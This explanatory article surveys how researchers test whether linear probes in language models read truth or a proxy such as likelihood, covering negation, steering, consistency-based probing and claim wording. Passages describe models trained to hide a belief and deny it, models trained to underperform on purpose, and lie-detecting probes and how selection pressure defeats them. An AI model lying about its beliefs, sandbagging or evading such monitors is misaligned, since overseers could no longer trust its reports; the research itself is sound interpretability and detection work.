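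The model may also treat claims about unknown places as false, in which case the probe could be reporting the model's classification correctly. Negation helps to check this. If the model treats "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" as false, it should treat the version with "not" as true, and a truth probe should switch from "false" to "true". If the probe instead gives both versions the same confident label, it can't be tracking what the model treats as true. This could happen because the probe relies on a proxy or because the statements are too far from the training data.

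Whatever the cause, the probe is unsafe to use on claims the model may know nothing about. Its held-out accuracy does not show this, because every held-out statement was either true or false.

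## Tests that change the activations

A probe can read a signal that the rest of the model doesn't use. For example, a model's activations might contain two numbers, both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while its later layers use only the second. A probe that reads only the first number would be right every time, but flipping that number's sign would have no effect on the model's answers. Flipping the sign of the second number would reverse them.

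Accuracy tests only measure what the probe reads, so they cannot distinguish these two numbers, whether the statements are held out, negated or about a new subject. An intervention test changes the activation partway through the computation, lets the later layers run, and measures the effect on the output.

### Removing and correcting information

A successful probe meets Harding's Information criterion, but Harding has two further criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The Use criterion requires the model to use the information to perform its task. The Misrepresentation criterion requires that an activation could, at least in principle, represent the property incorrectly, because representations should help explain a model's failures as well as its successes.

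Harding proposes an intervention to test each of these criteria:

- **Removal** reduces the information that an activation carries about the property and leaves everything else unchanged. If the output gets worse, the model was using the information.
- **Correction** moves the activation towards the property's actual value, again leaving everything else unchanged. If the output improves, the original activation misrepresented the property.

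In Harding's imagined example, the language model BERT misclassifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation to indicate a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

Nobody knows exactly how a model's later layers read a property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. Removal succeeds if every plausible, successful probe becomes less certain. For example, if a probe's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60, its uncertainty rises from 0.29 bits to 0.97. Every such probe must become less certain because the information may be stored twice, as in the example with two numbers. Removal must also leave everything else unchanged, so probes for other properties should give almost the same predictions as before.

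Existing methods only approximate the removal of one property from the activations without affecting others. One common method, which Ying and colleagues used, is to repeatedly fit a linear probe and remove the direction it finds. Harding points out that a nonlinear probe may still detect the property afterwards, and that the deletions can damage information about other properties. If removing information about truth also removes information about likelihood, the loss of either could explain a worse output. Harding accepts that when two properties are so closely correlated that nobody can change one without the other, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

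Herrmann and Levinstein also require that a model use its belief-like representations, but they think this use is harder to test with beliefs than with grammar. If a researcher changes the activation for "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". Changing a belief has no such fixed effect, because the output also depends on the model's goals. For example, more accurate beliefs would help both an honest speaker and a deceiver, who would say different things.

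One suggested test is to change a model's activation for a belief and look for worse performance on tasks that depend on that belief. For example, a model might be asked to choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to take out in the rain. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then picks the newspaper, that is some evidence that the model uses that activation to choose.

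### Steering true-or-false answers

Marks and Tegmark tested whether they could make a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by adding a probe's direction to its activations:

1. Train a probe on one collection of statements, such as the city statements.
2. Scale its direction so that adding it to the average false statement's activation gives the probe score of the average true statement.
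3. Show the model two Spanish translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", then an unlabelled one followed by "This statement is:".
4. Add the scaled vector if the unlabelled statement is false, or subtract it if the statement is true. The change applies at the end of the statement, to the activations that their earlier replacement experiment had linked to the model's answer.
5. Record the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE".

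They report the result as a share of the normal difference between true and false statements. For steering from false to true, it is

$$\frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

where each $D$ is an average of the quantity in step 5. If $D$ is normally −0.5 for false statements and 0.7 for true ones, and steering raises the false ones to 0.46, the effect is 0.96/1.2 = 0.8. A value of 0 means that steering did nothing. A value of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones.

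The table gives the effects on two LLaMA-2 models. In each cell, the first number is for false to true and the second for true to false.

| Training data | Method | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
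| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.46 |
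| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

The two methods were about equally accurate at classifying the Spanish translations, but the difference of means had a much larger causal effect on the 13B model. The gap was smaller on the 70B model. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made probes more accurate on the translations, but on the 13B model it reduced the causal effect of the difference of means from 0.71 to 0.26 when shifting false statements toward true.

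The scaling in step 2 may explain part of the difference between the methods. Suppose the average true and false activations differ by (2, 0), and logistic regression has found the direction (1, −1) because the second number helps it cancel out an unrelated feature. Adding (1, −1) raises this probe's score by 2, as much as adding (2, 0) would. But if the later layers use only the first number, adding (1, −1) has only half the effect of adding (2, 0). In general, the scaled logistic regression vector is the projection of the difference of means onto the probe's direction, so it can never be longer than that difference. In this experiment, the vector added for logistic regression was therefore shorter, as well as pointing in a different direction.

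The difference of means isn't always the better method for steering. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), which studies how models represent a user's communicative intent, reports that a logistic regression direction steered the models but a difference-of-means direction did not. The two directions came from different layers, so the results may differ because of the layer rather than the method.

### A direction for likely text

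The last row of the table is a problem for anyone who takes steering as proof that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark derived its direction from passages with likely or unlikely endings, without true or false labels, yet it strongly affected the models' judgments of truth. They describe it as a surprisingly good baseline, though weaker than the truth directions. On the 70B model, however, it was more effective at changing judgments from false to true than three of the four difference-of-means truth directions.

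Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood are closely correlated on the Spanish translations. A model that judged these translations partly by likelihood would usually be right, and changing its likelihood signal would change its answers. But they do not explain why the direction steered so well when probes trained on likely text were poor at classifying true and false statements in general.

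One possible answer is that a vector can steer well even if it makes a poor probe. Suppose the later layers read truth from the first number, and the direction for likely text is (2, 6). Adding this vector raises the first number by 2, as much as a pure truth vector of (2, 0) would. But a probe with the direction (2, 6) depends mostly on the second number, so it can misclassify many statements. If so, the vector for likely text steers well because it happens to contain some of the truth signal, and the model need not be using likelihood to determine truth.

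Repeating the experiment on negated translations would help decide between these explanations, because likely negated statements are usually false. If the model infers truth from likelihood and the word "not", making a negated statement seem more likely should push its answer towards "FALSE". If the vector works because it overlaps with a general truth signal, it should still push the answer towards "TRUE".

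### Comparing correct and random continuations

Two of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's five criteria for judging a truth probe involve changing the model's activations. Manipulation requires that moving activations along the probe's direction predictably change the model's output. Locality requires that the change mainly affect words relevant to truth. If a researcher pushes a model towards answering "no" and this mainly makes "elephant" more likely, the direction fails the locality criterion.

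They test both criteria with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much the same intervention changes two outcomes. The model reads an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in". They add the probe's direction to the activation at the last token in one run and subtract it in another. Each time, they record the change in the log probability of the correct continuation, "Latvia", and of a random continuation with the same number of tokens. The invented numbers below show the calculation.

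| Continuation | Change after adding | Change after subtracting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Random | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

The effect specific to the correct continuation is 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5. In symbols, this interaction is

$$\beta_3 = (\Delta_c^+ - \Delta_c^-) - (\Delta_r^+ - \Delta_r^-)$$

where $\Delta$ is a change in log probability, $c$ and $r$ stand for the correct and random continuations, and the signs show whether the researchers added or subtracted the direction. If the direction affected both continuations equally, $\beta_3$ would be zero. To compare probes, they divide $\beta_3$ by the standard deviation of the variation that their statistical model leaves unexplained, and take the absolute value.

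For each of the 48 model-dataset combinations, they took the five layers where the probe classified best and used the one with the median $\beta_3$, so that an unusual layer would not determine the result. The table shows the pooled effects at the larger of their two doses, which was three standard deviations of the probe's scores.

| Probe | Pooled effect | 95% interval | Significant effects |
|---|---|---|---|
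| Three-class probe, "true" direction | 0.439 | 0.357–0.520 | 41 of 48 |
| Two-class probe with truth and polarity directions | 0.411 | 0.332–0.491 | 40 of 48 |
| Support vector machine on the last token, "true" direction | 0.334 | 0.267–0.402 | 34 of 48 |
| Difference of means | 0.155 | 0.116–0.193 | 24 of 48 |

The second probe uses the method that Bürger and colleagues designed to handle negation. It steered almost as well as the three-class probe, with a difference well within the margin of error, but it failed the criteria for held-out accuracy and transfer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that its direction affects the output but is noisy. Some of its classification errors may have come from the statements about invented things, which two-class probes were not trained on.

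The difference of means did worst here, although it usually steered best in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. The two sets of experiments used different models and scaling, and they measured different outputs. Marks and Tegmark changed activations at the end of a complete statement and measured how the model classified it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad changed them before the country's name, when the claim was still incomplete, and measured which word the model was likely to produce next. A direction could affect one of these outputs without affecting the other.

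Taking the absolute value hides the direction of the effect. The score would be the same whether pushing towards "true" made the correct continuation more likely or less likely by the same amount. Averages of absolute values also tend to be above zero even when there is no real effect, so the count of significant results is a useful check, though it doesn't depend on direction either.

Comparing against a random continuation also makes the test easy to pass. "Latvia" makes the statement true, but it is also likely text, matches common belief and names a country. Random tokens usually have none of these properties, so a direction that tracks any one of them could pass. The design is therefore too weak to support Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's claim that a probe meeting the manipulation criterion shows that the model tracks truth linearly and uses it to compute its output. Comparing "Latvia" with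 "Estonia" would at least show whether the direction does more than favour the names of countries.

Random directions are another control, because a large enough push in any direction might change the output. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested a learned direction for correct answers in Qwen2-7B on 617 held-out questions. Going from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one changed the result by 9.1 percentage points. A random direction changed it by −0.8 points and a direction at right angles to the learned one by −0.3, and neither change was significant. This shows that the effect depends on the direction of the push, but a direction for a proxy could pass the same test.

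### Accurate directions that do not steer

Some directions that separate true statements from false ones very well have little useful effect on the output. Ying and colleagues steered a model along the general truth directions from their joint probe and along directions specific to one kind of truth. Steering along the specific directions mostly raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general directions slightly lowered it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may play no causal role in making the model's outputs truthful. If so, the directions that transfer best across subjects may be ones the model doesn't use.

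A failed intervention doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information. The change may be too small, or later layers may use another copy of the signal. Harding notes that backup mechanisms may cancel out a change made early in the model. Making the change larger doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can push activations so far outside their usual range that the model behaves strangely for unrelated reasons. A negative result is more convincing if it holds across several layers and sizes of change.

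### Telling truth from a proxy

If steering works, the direction matters to the output, at least for the statements and task tested. It may still represent a proxy, because models use proxies too. In a study Yetman describes, BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by whether all the second sentence's words appeared in the first. Changing a signal for shared words could therefore change BERT's judgments, even though the signal doesn't represent logical entailment.

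To separate truth from a named proxy such as likelihood, a researcher needs to change one while holding the other fixed. This is Harding's requirement to leave everything else unchanged, applied to the most worrying alternative. If $\theta$ is the truth direction and $\ell$ is the direction of a likelihood probe, then

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \ell}{\ell \cdot \ell}\,\ell$$

is the part of the truth direction that leaves the likelihood probe's score unchanged. For example, if $\theta$ is (3, 1) and $\ell$ is (0, 1), then $\theta'$ is (3, 0). Swapping the two directions in the formula gives a vector $\ell'$ that changes the likelihood score but not the truth score. Several likelihood probes would be better than one, because the model may represent likelihood along more than one direction.

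The researcher then applies both vectors at several strengths to true but unlikely statements and false but likely ones. The model should already judge these statements correctly, because otherwise it may be using likelihood instead of truth.

| Effect of $\theta'$ on the verdict | Effect of $\ell'$ on the verdict | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The probe's direction affects the verdict through truth or something other than likelihood |
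| Small | Large | The probe's direction affected the verdict through likelihood |
| Large | Large | The model uses both, or the separation is incomplete |
| Small | Small | The dose or layer is wrong, or the model uses neither signal |

The first pattern supports truth over likelihood. It would be more convincing if $\ell'$ still changed the probabilities the model gives to likely and unlikely text, because that would show the vector was strong enough to have an effect. The researcher should also ask "Is this statement false?" in some trials, where pushing a statement towards truth should make "no" more likely. A direction that only favours words such as "TRUE" or "yes" would fail this check.

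Marks and Tegmark have directions for truth and likely text, but they tested them only on translations where the two properties nearly always agree. The same method could separate truth from other proxies that someone can label, but not from a proxy such as "accepted by the scientific community", which nobody can reliably label separately from truth.

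## How to word a claim when some proxies remain

No finite set of tests can establish that a probe reads truth rather than a proxy. If the city probe has passed tests on 5,000 statements of ten kinds, it could still be reading the property "true, for statements of those ten kinds, and commonly believed, for all others". This property agrees with truth on all 5,000 statements, so no result on them can count against it. Testing an eleventh kind could rule it out, but would not rule out a similar property that covers all eleven kinds.

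That property is contrived, and a model is unlikely to represent it. But a long list of tests can also miss more natural properties, because researchers can only test for proxies they have thought of. On Gemma 4, for example, the "Did you lie?" probe passed three tests against named proxies and then failed the shared-persona test.

A claim about one named proxy is easier to establish. Suppose truth and likelihood disagree on 200 statements, and the probe matches truth on 182 of them (91%). It matches likelihood on the other 9%, so the researcher can say that likelihood doesn't explain most of the probe's classifications on statements like these.

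The qualification "on statements like these" matters. The result also applies only to one model, layer and token position, and to likelihood as the researcher measured it. Likelihood may still have a smaller influence on the probe, which could explain some of the 18 errors.

### Proxies that labels cannot separate from truth

The labels for a truth probe come from sources that record what experts agree on, such as atlases and textbooks, so a labelled test can expose only some proxies.

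| Proxy | Statements that would separate it from truth | Who could label them |
|---|---|---|
| True and contains no negation | True statements with "not" | Anyone who knows the fact |
| Likely text | True but unlikely statements, false but likely ones | Anyone who knows the fact |
| Commonly believed | Popular misconceptions, obscure facts | Experts |
| Accepted by experts | Errors that experts now share | Nobody at present |
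| True and verifiable | Truths that nobody can verify | Nobody |

Experts can correct the public, but nobody can yet correct the experts in the same way.

A computer can reliably label some statements that no expert has considered, such as a statement about the product of two seven-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Such statements separate truth from "some expert has accepted this", but not from "experts would accept this if they checked".

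The last two proxies in the table make no practical difference for statements about cities, but they matter for open questions. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include whether string theory is the right framework for quantum gravity and whether most people benefit from multivitamins.

### Training on consistency instead of labels

One way to avoid the limits of labels is to train a probe without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method for this called Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS. It takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", exactly one of which is true, and looks for a direction along which the two always get opposite verdicts. The paper argues that few other features in a language model are likely to be as consistent as truth.

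If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two statements, the loss for the pair is

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes uninformative answers, such as 0.5 for both statements. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. If both are 0.9, the loss is 1.45.

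Swapping the two probabilities in every pair leaves the loss unchanged, so the method doesn't determine which side is "true". Researchers choose whichever reading gives the higher accuracy, which makes 50% the lowest possible score.

Levinstein and Herrmann report that the original CCS experiments often reached accuracies above 80%. They then tried CCS themselves on LLaMA 30b, using science facts, statements about companies, and the negations of both. The table gives results for small neural networks trained on three layers.

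| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 0.552 | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 0.568 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 0.502 | 0.389 | 0.601 |

The losses are very low. A probe that gave every statement the same probability would have a loss of at least 0.2, which it would reach by always outputting 0.4. Yet the probes' accuracy was only 50% to 57% across training runs. At two of the layers, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation, giving affirmative statements a value near 1 and negated ones a value near 0. A probe that detects negation is perfectly consistent, because it gives a statement and its negation opposite values, but those values don't depend on whether the statement is true.

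Levinstein and Herrmann had tried to prevent this by subtracting the average activation of each group and dividing by its standard deviation. They accept that a better method of hiding the negation might work. Their deeper objection is that consistency fits too many properties. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", and $\neg$ means "not". If $P$ is "commonly believed", a probe could give $x$ the probability that it is true and commonly believed, and give its negation the probability that $x$ is false or not commonly believed. These always add up to 1. For an obscure truth, the probe would confidently give the wrong answer and still have no loss.

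The proof requires the probe to treat the two members of a pair differently. If it applied "true and commonly believed" separately to an obscure fact and its negation, both would score near 0, and the first term of the loss would be near 1. Consistency on obscure facts is therefore some evidence against that simpler proxy. Levinstein and Herrmann grant that checking more laws of probability would rule out some properties, but not enough to isolate truth.

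Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved more generally that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question. If $h$ is 1 when the question has the feature and 0 when it doesn't, the probe can output $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. These probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is exactly zero. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested what CCS learns in practice.

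In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues prompted Chinchilla-70B with film reviews labelled positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods predicted the sentiment of the reviews well without the added words, but their accuracy fell to 50% with them. In many runs, the CCS probe instead predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. The researchers conclude that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

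CCS can still work well on suitable data. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) applied it to Llama-2-7b and got 99% accuracy on Marks and Tegmark's city statements. On COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, accuracy was 59% at the answer token and 48% at the full stop.

They traced the failure on COPA to the data. Their variant of CCS finds several consistent directions and measures how strongly each separates the pairs. On COPA, the strongest direction tracked whether an answer was pleasant. For a man cutting into a long line, "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him" were far apart on it. The second direction gave the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run. This method is a useful check on whether the pairs differ in more than one way. But a single strong direction doesn't show which property it represents,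 and on the city statements, truth and common belief could share a direction.

CCS accuracies also need to be compared with those of untrained probes with random weights, a baseline that Farquhar and colleagues included. A high probe output can be read as either "true" or "false", and researchers choose the more accurate reading, so even a random probe always scores at least 50%. On some easy datasets, random probes average about 75%, so a CCS accuracy of 80% would be only about 5 points better than no training.

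### Models whose beliefs researchers have checked

Another approach is to test probes on a model's own beliefs about matters on which experts have no opinion, so that a probe can't catch a lie by tracking what experts accept. Cooney and colleagues trained Qwen models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One model believes that the user is female. It uses the feminine form "allée" when it translates the user's sentence about going to a bakery into French, but when the user asks directly, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

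Checking the belief is essential. A model trained to make a false statement might come to believe it, or might learn the reply as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier models of this kind and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They checked their own models in two ways:

1. They kept only the answers for which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief.
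2. For two types of hidden behaviour, they gave the models new tasks in which the belief mattered but the prompt didn't mention it, such as the translation.

On the new tasks, Qwen 3.5 assumed the trained gender in 60% of cases and Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. Models trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions. Rates below 100% are expected, because a model can often answer such questions without using the belief.

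Of the detectors that didn't read the model's reasoning, the "Did you lie?" probe had the best balanced accuracy, at 0.65. Its AUROC was 0.75, so a badly placed threshold may explain part of its poor result. When the model was instructed rather than trained to behave the same way about gender, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85. This suggests the training made the lies harder to detect. A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions was near chance even on the instructed version.

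Cooney and colleagues point out that showing a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that researchers can already detect in some setting. Another language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

Testing a probe on verified beliefs rules out expert opinion as a proxy but introduces another. A probe that passed might detect only beliefs that the model states in its reasoning, so the results would support a claim about those beliefs, not about beliefs the model never puts into words.

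### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model. Coherence goes further than the consistency that CCS looks for. The probe should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and it should give the same score to rewordings such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup".

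Each requirement is too weak by itself.

| Requirement | A property that could meet it without being truth |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | True and contains no negation, if every test statement is affirmative |
| Coherence | A random word at the end of the question, under the CCS loss |
| Uniformity | Generally accepted |
| Use | Shared words, when a model judges whether one sentence follows from another |

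*JevBench* (2026) gives another example of coherence without accuracy, in models' answers instead of their activations. It tests whether answers obey 50 laws of probability and choice. A reference that spread its probability evenly regardless of the question scored higher than all 21 models tested, although its accuracy was at chance.

The four requirements are harder to meet together than separately. The random word is coherent but inaccurate, and "true and contains no negation" fails once the test includes negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four as matters of degree, so a representation can be more or less belief-like. They also describe uniformity as partly practical. If a model stored truth in different places for simple and complex statements, this would still count as uniform as long as researchers could reliably predict where to look.

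In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four requirements using linear probes on the main activations and on single attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Training on diverse data produced directions consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support attributing beliefs to language models under some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

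This is better evidence than accuracy alone, and it makes many contrived proxies unlikely. But moderate coherence is a significant weakness, because if a probe labels related statements inconsistently, some of the labels must be wrong. The conclusion about belief also depends on which account of belief one accepts.

Even perfect results on all four requirements would not rule out that a probe tracks expert opinion instead of truth. Suppose A and B are settled facts, C is an open question, and the three are independent of one another. All eight ways of labeling them true or false are coherent. Accuracy on A and B leaves two, which differ only on C. The uniformity requirement is that the model represents C in the same way as A and B, and the use requirement is that the representation affects the output. A model that represented what experts accept, and relied on that when writing, could meet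 both.

Coherence would help if the experts were divided about C. A probe for expert acceptance should then give low scores to both C and its negation, which a coherent truth probe would not do. But if the experts agreed and were wrong, a probe for expert acceptance could still meet all four requirements.

### When a proxy is good enough

A more sceptical view is that correlations can't settle what an activation represents, however many researchers collect. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a published dialogue, illustrates this with an old philosophical example. Someone sees a cow through the window at night and takes it for a horse. We would normally call this a mistake. But the same mental state also occurs whenever the person sees a horse, so it correlates perfectly with "horse, or cow at night". If that is what it represents, the person made no mistake.

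The same ambiguity affects truth probes. If a probe labels a popular misconception "true", the model may represent truth but misclassify this claim, or it may represent "true or popularly believed" and classify the claim correctly.

The dialogue suggests looking at what training selected the representation to do, just as a heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails. A reader's comment proposes looking at predictions instead. If the light comes on and shows another animal, someone who expected a horse was mistaken, but someone who expected either animal was not. To apply this to a language model, suppose a probe gives a high score to the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If the model represents the claim as true, it should also predict that an astronaut on the Moon could see the wall. If it represents the claim only as popular, it should predict that many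 people would repeat it, but not that the astronaut could see the wall.

Yetman holds that not every correlation is spurious, and that whether relying on a proxy is a failure depends on the task and the environment. For example, a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right works well for a driver who stays on them.

A truth probe that tracks a proxy can still be reliable if it is used only on statements where truth and the proxy rarely disagree. If it tracks the proxy exactly, its error rate is how often the two disagree on the statements it judges. That rate may be very different in the training data.

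A proxy that disagrees with truth on only a small share of statements can still do harm if the errors fall on a rare class. Suppose an editor checks 1,000 statements about cities, of which 20 are false. Likelihood disagrees with truth on only 10 of the 1,000, but 5 of those are false statements that look likely. A probe that tracked likelihood would be 99% accurate and still miss a quarter of the false statements.

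Whether that is acceptable depends on how the probe is used. A probe that catches 15 of the 20 errors may be useful if a person also checks every statement. That would satisfy Cooney and colleagues' weak hope for lie detectors. Their strong hope is to make confident claims about a model's beliefs, which would require a probe that relies much less on proxies.

Using a probe can also make discordant statements more common. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the selection favours false answers that the probe scores as true. Training a model against the probe's score could have a stronger effect. Cooney and colleagues list the lack of such pressure as a limitation of their tests. A proxy that is harmless when a probe only monitors a model may therefore be harmful when the probe's score is used to select answers.

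### Wording the claim

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* is a good example of careful wording. The paper acknowledges that its probes may track coherence or likelihood. Because chat format shifts the scores, it also reports differences between groups of statements rather than treating each score as meaningful on its own.

Suppose the researcher has retrained the city probe on both affirmative and negated statements and run the following tests. The results are invented.

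| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| New cities, affirmative statements | 95% correct |
| New cities, negated statements | 93% correct |
| Words-only classifier, untrained model | 50% correct each |
| 200 statements where truth and likelihood disagree | 91% correct, interval 86% to 94% |
| Answers where truth and instructions disagree | AUROC 0.12 |
| Medicines | 81% correct, compared with 94% for a probe trained on medicines |
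| Steering with likelihood held fixed | 60% of the normal difference between false and true, compared with 1% for random directions |

These results support some claims but not others. The table below lists the claims in order, from the easiest to establish to one that no test could establish.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can the researcher make it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The probe predicts the labels of new city statements with 95% accuracy." | A split by city, an untouched test set and a confidence interval | Yes |
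| "Truth labels for city statements are linearly decodable from this layer, beyond what the wording gives away." | The above, plus a words-only baseline and controls for memorisation | Yes |
| "Likelihood does not explain most of the probe's verdicts on city statements." | Discordant statements of both kinds, scored without refitting | Yes |
| "The probe also predicts truth for medicines." | Transfer without retraining, compared with a probe trained on medicines | Yes, but less accurately |
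| "The probe's direction affects the model's true-or-false answers, and not only through likelihood." | Steering with likelihood held fixed, plus random directions | Yes, for the task tested |
| "The probe detects what the model believes, even when the model says otherwise." | Verified beliefs, and good results on all four requirements | No |
| "The probe reads truth and no proxy." | No finite set of tests is enough | No |

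The researcher needs separate evidence for each claim, because showing one doesn't always establish the others. For example, a direction can steer a model without transferring to statements about medicines.

An accurate claim includes the AUROC of 0.12, which is close to a complete reversal, alongside the successes. The probe may still be useful for checking plain statements, but the result rules out calling it a general lie detector.

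The researcher could summarize the results like this:

> On this model and layer, a linear probe predicts whether statements placing a city in a country are true, with 95% accuracy on affirmative statements and 93% on negated ones. Likelihood does not explain most of its predictions. The probe is less accurate on statements about medicines, and it tends to fail when an instruction conflicts with the truth. We did not test it on statements about unknown places. Our labels cannot distinguish truth from expert consensus, so these results do not show how the probe would perform on questions that experts have not settled or have got wrong.
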